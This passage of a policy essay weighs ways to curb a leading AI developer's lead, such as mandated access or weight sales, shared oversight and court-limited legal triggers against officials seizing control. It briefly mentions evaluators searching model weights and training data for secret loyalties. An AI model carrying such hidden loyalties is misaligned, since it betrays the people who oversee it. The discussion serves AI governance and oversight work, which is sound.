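Forethought suggests two ways to limit a leader's advantage. The leader could be required to sell cheap access to models close to its best. It could also be required to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best. If effective computing power grows ninefold a year, a tenfold gap is about a year of progress. If progress is twice as fast, the gap is about six months. The weights rule would therefore give rivals a more recent model when capabilities were advancing fastest and safeguards had the least time to catch up.

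Selling access to a hosted model is the safer of the two, although GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* warns that even this needs careful rules against malicious use. It is better to share oversight first, which could mean evaluators searching the weights and training data for secret loyalties on the developer's own machines. Any wider sharing should vary by capability. For example, hospitals might use a hosted model to find flaws in their systems, but nobody would gain access to its knowledge of biological weapons.

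Rivals would be less independent under this design than if they had their own models. If the leader obstructed the evaluators or a court failed to protect them, outsiders would have much less to fall back on.

### Giving officials a pretext to take control

A president who wanted the strongest AI for the government could cite a finding that the AI's developer had become too powerful. Giving the government that AI might be worse than leaving the developer with too much power, because the government already has an army and a police force. There is some reason to worry that officials prefer narrow access. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) notes that the American government opposed Anthropic's pledge to give more companies access to Mythos.

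Defenders of triggers can reply that officials don't need a new pretext. Officials used export controls in June, and had already threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. A trigger with published conditions and fixed consequences could leave officials less discretion than those powers do. This only partly answers the objection, since a new law might give officials political cover even if it gave them no new power.

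The law should therefore allow a finding to trigger only the listed duties. It could also require court approval for any remedy that would leave fewer independent organisations able to use the capability. A regulator could then make the leading developer admit evaluators, but could not move its model into a government laboratory and lock everyone else out. An emergency halt would still be possible if it applied to government agencies as well as the developer.

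Such a rule would apply only to the trigger law. Congress would have to amend export controls and other emergency powers separately, and no wording would stop officials willing to ignore the courts.

### Findings that would move each side

People who favour fewer developers should change their minds if several companies can protect their model weights about as well as one project. Governments could test this by having their own hackers try to steal models from each developer and from a secure government laboratory. The case for concentration would also weaken if open models kept matching restricted ones within a few months, because a single project can't contain a capability that anyone can download.

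If wider access helps attackers much more than defenders, people who favour having several developers should reconsider. A useful measure would be the proportion of serious flaws found through restricted programmes that system owners fixed before anyone could exploit them with open models. If that proportion stayed low even when defenders had several months' warning, giving the model to more defenders would not help much until they could fix flaws faster.

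A central project with reliable checks would also weaken the case for spreading access. Written voting rules are poor evidence that checks are reliable. A pilot in which allied governments blocked a decision they knew the US government badly wanted, and the US government complied, would be much more convincing.
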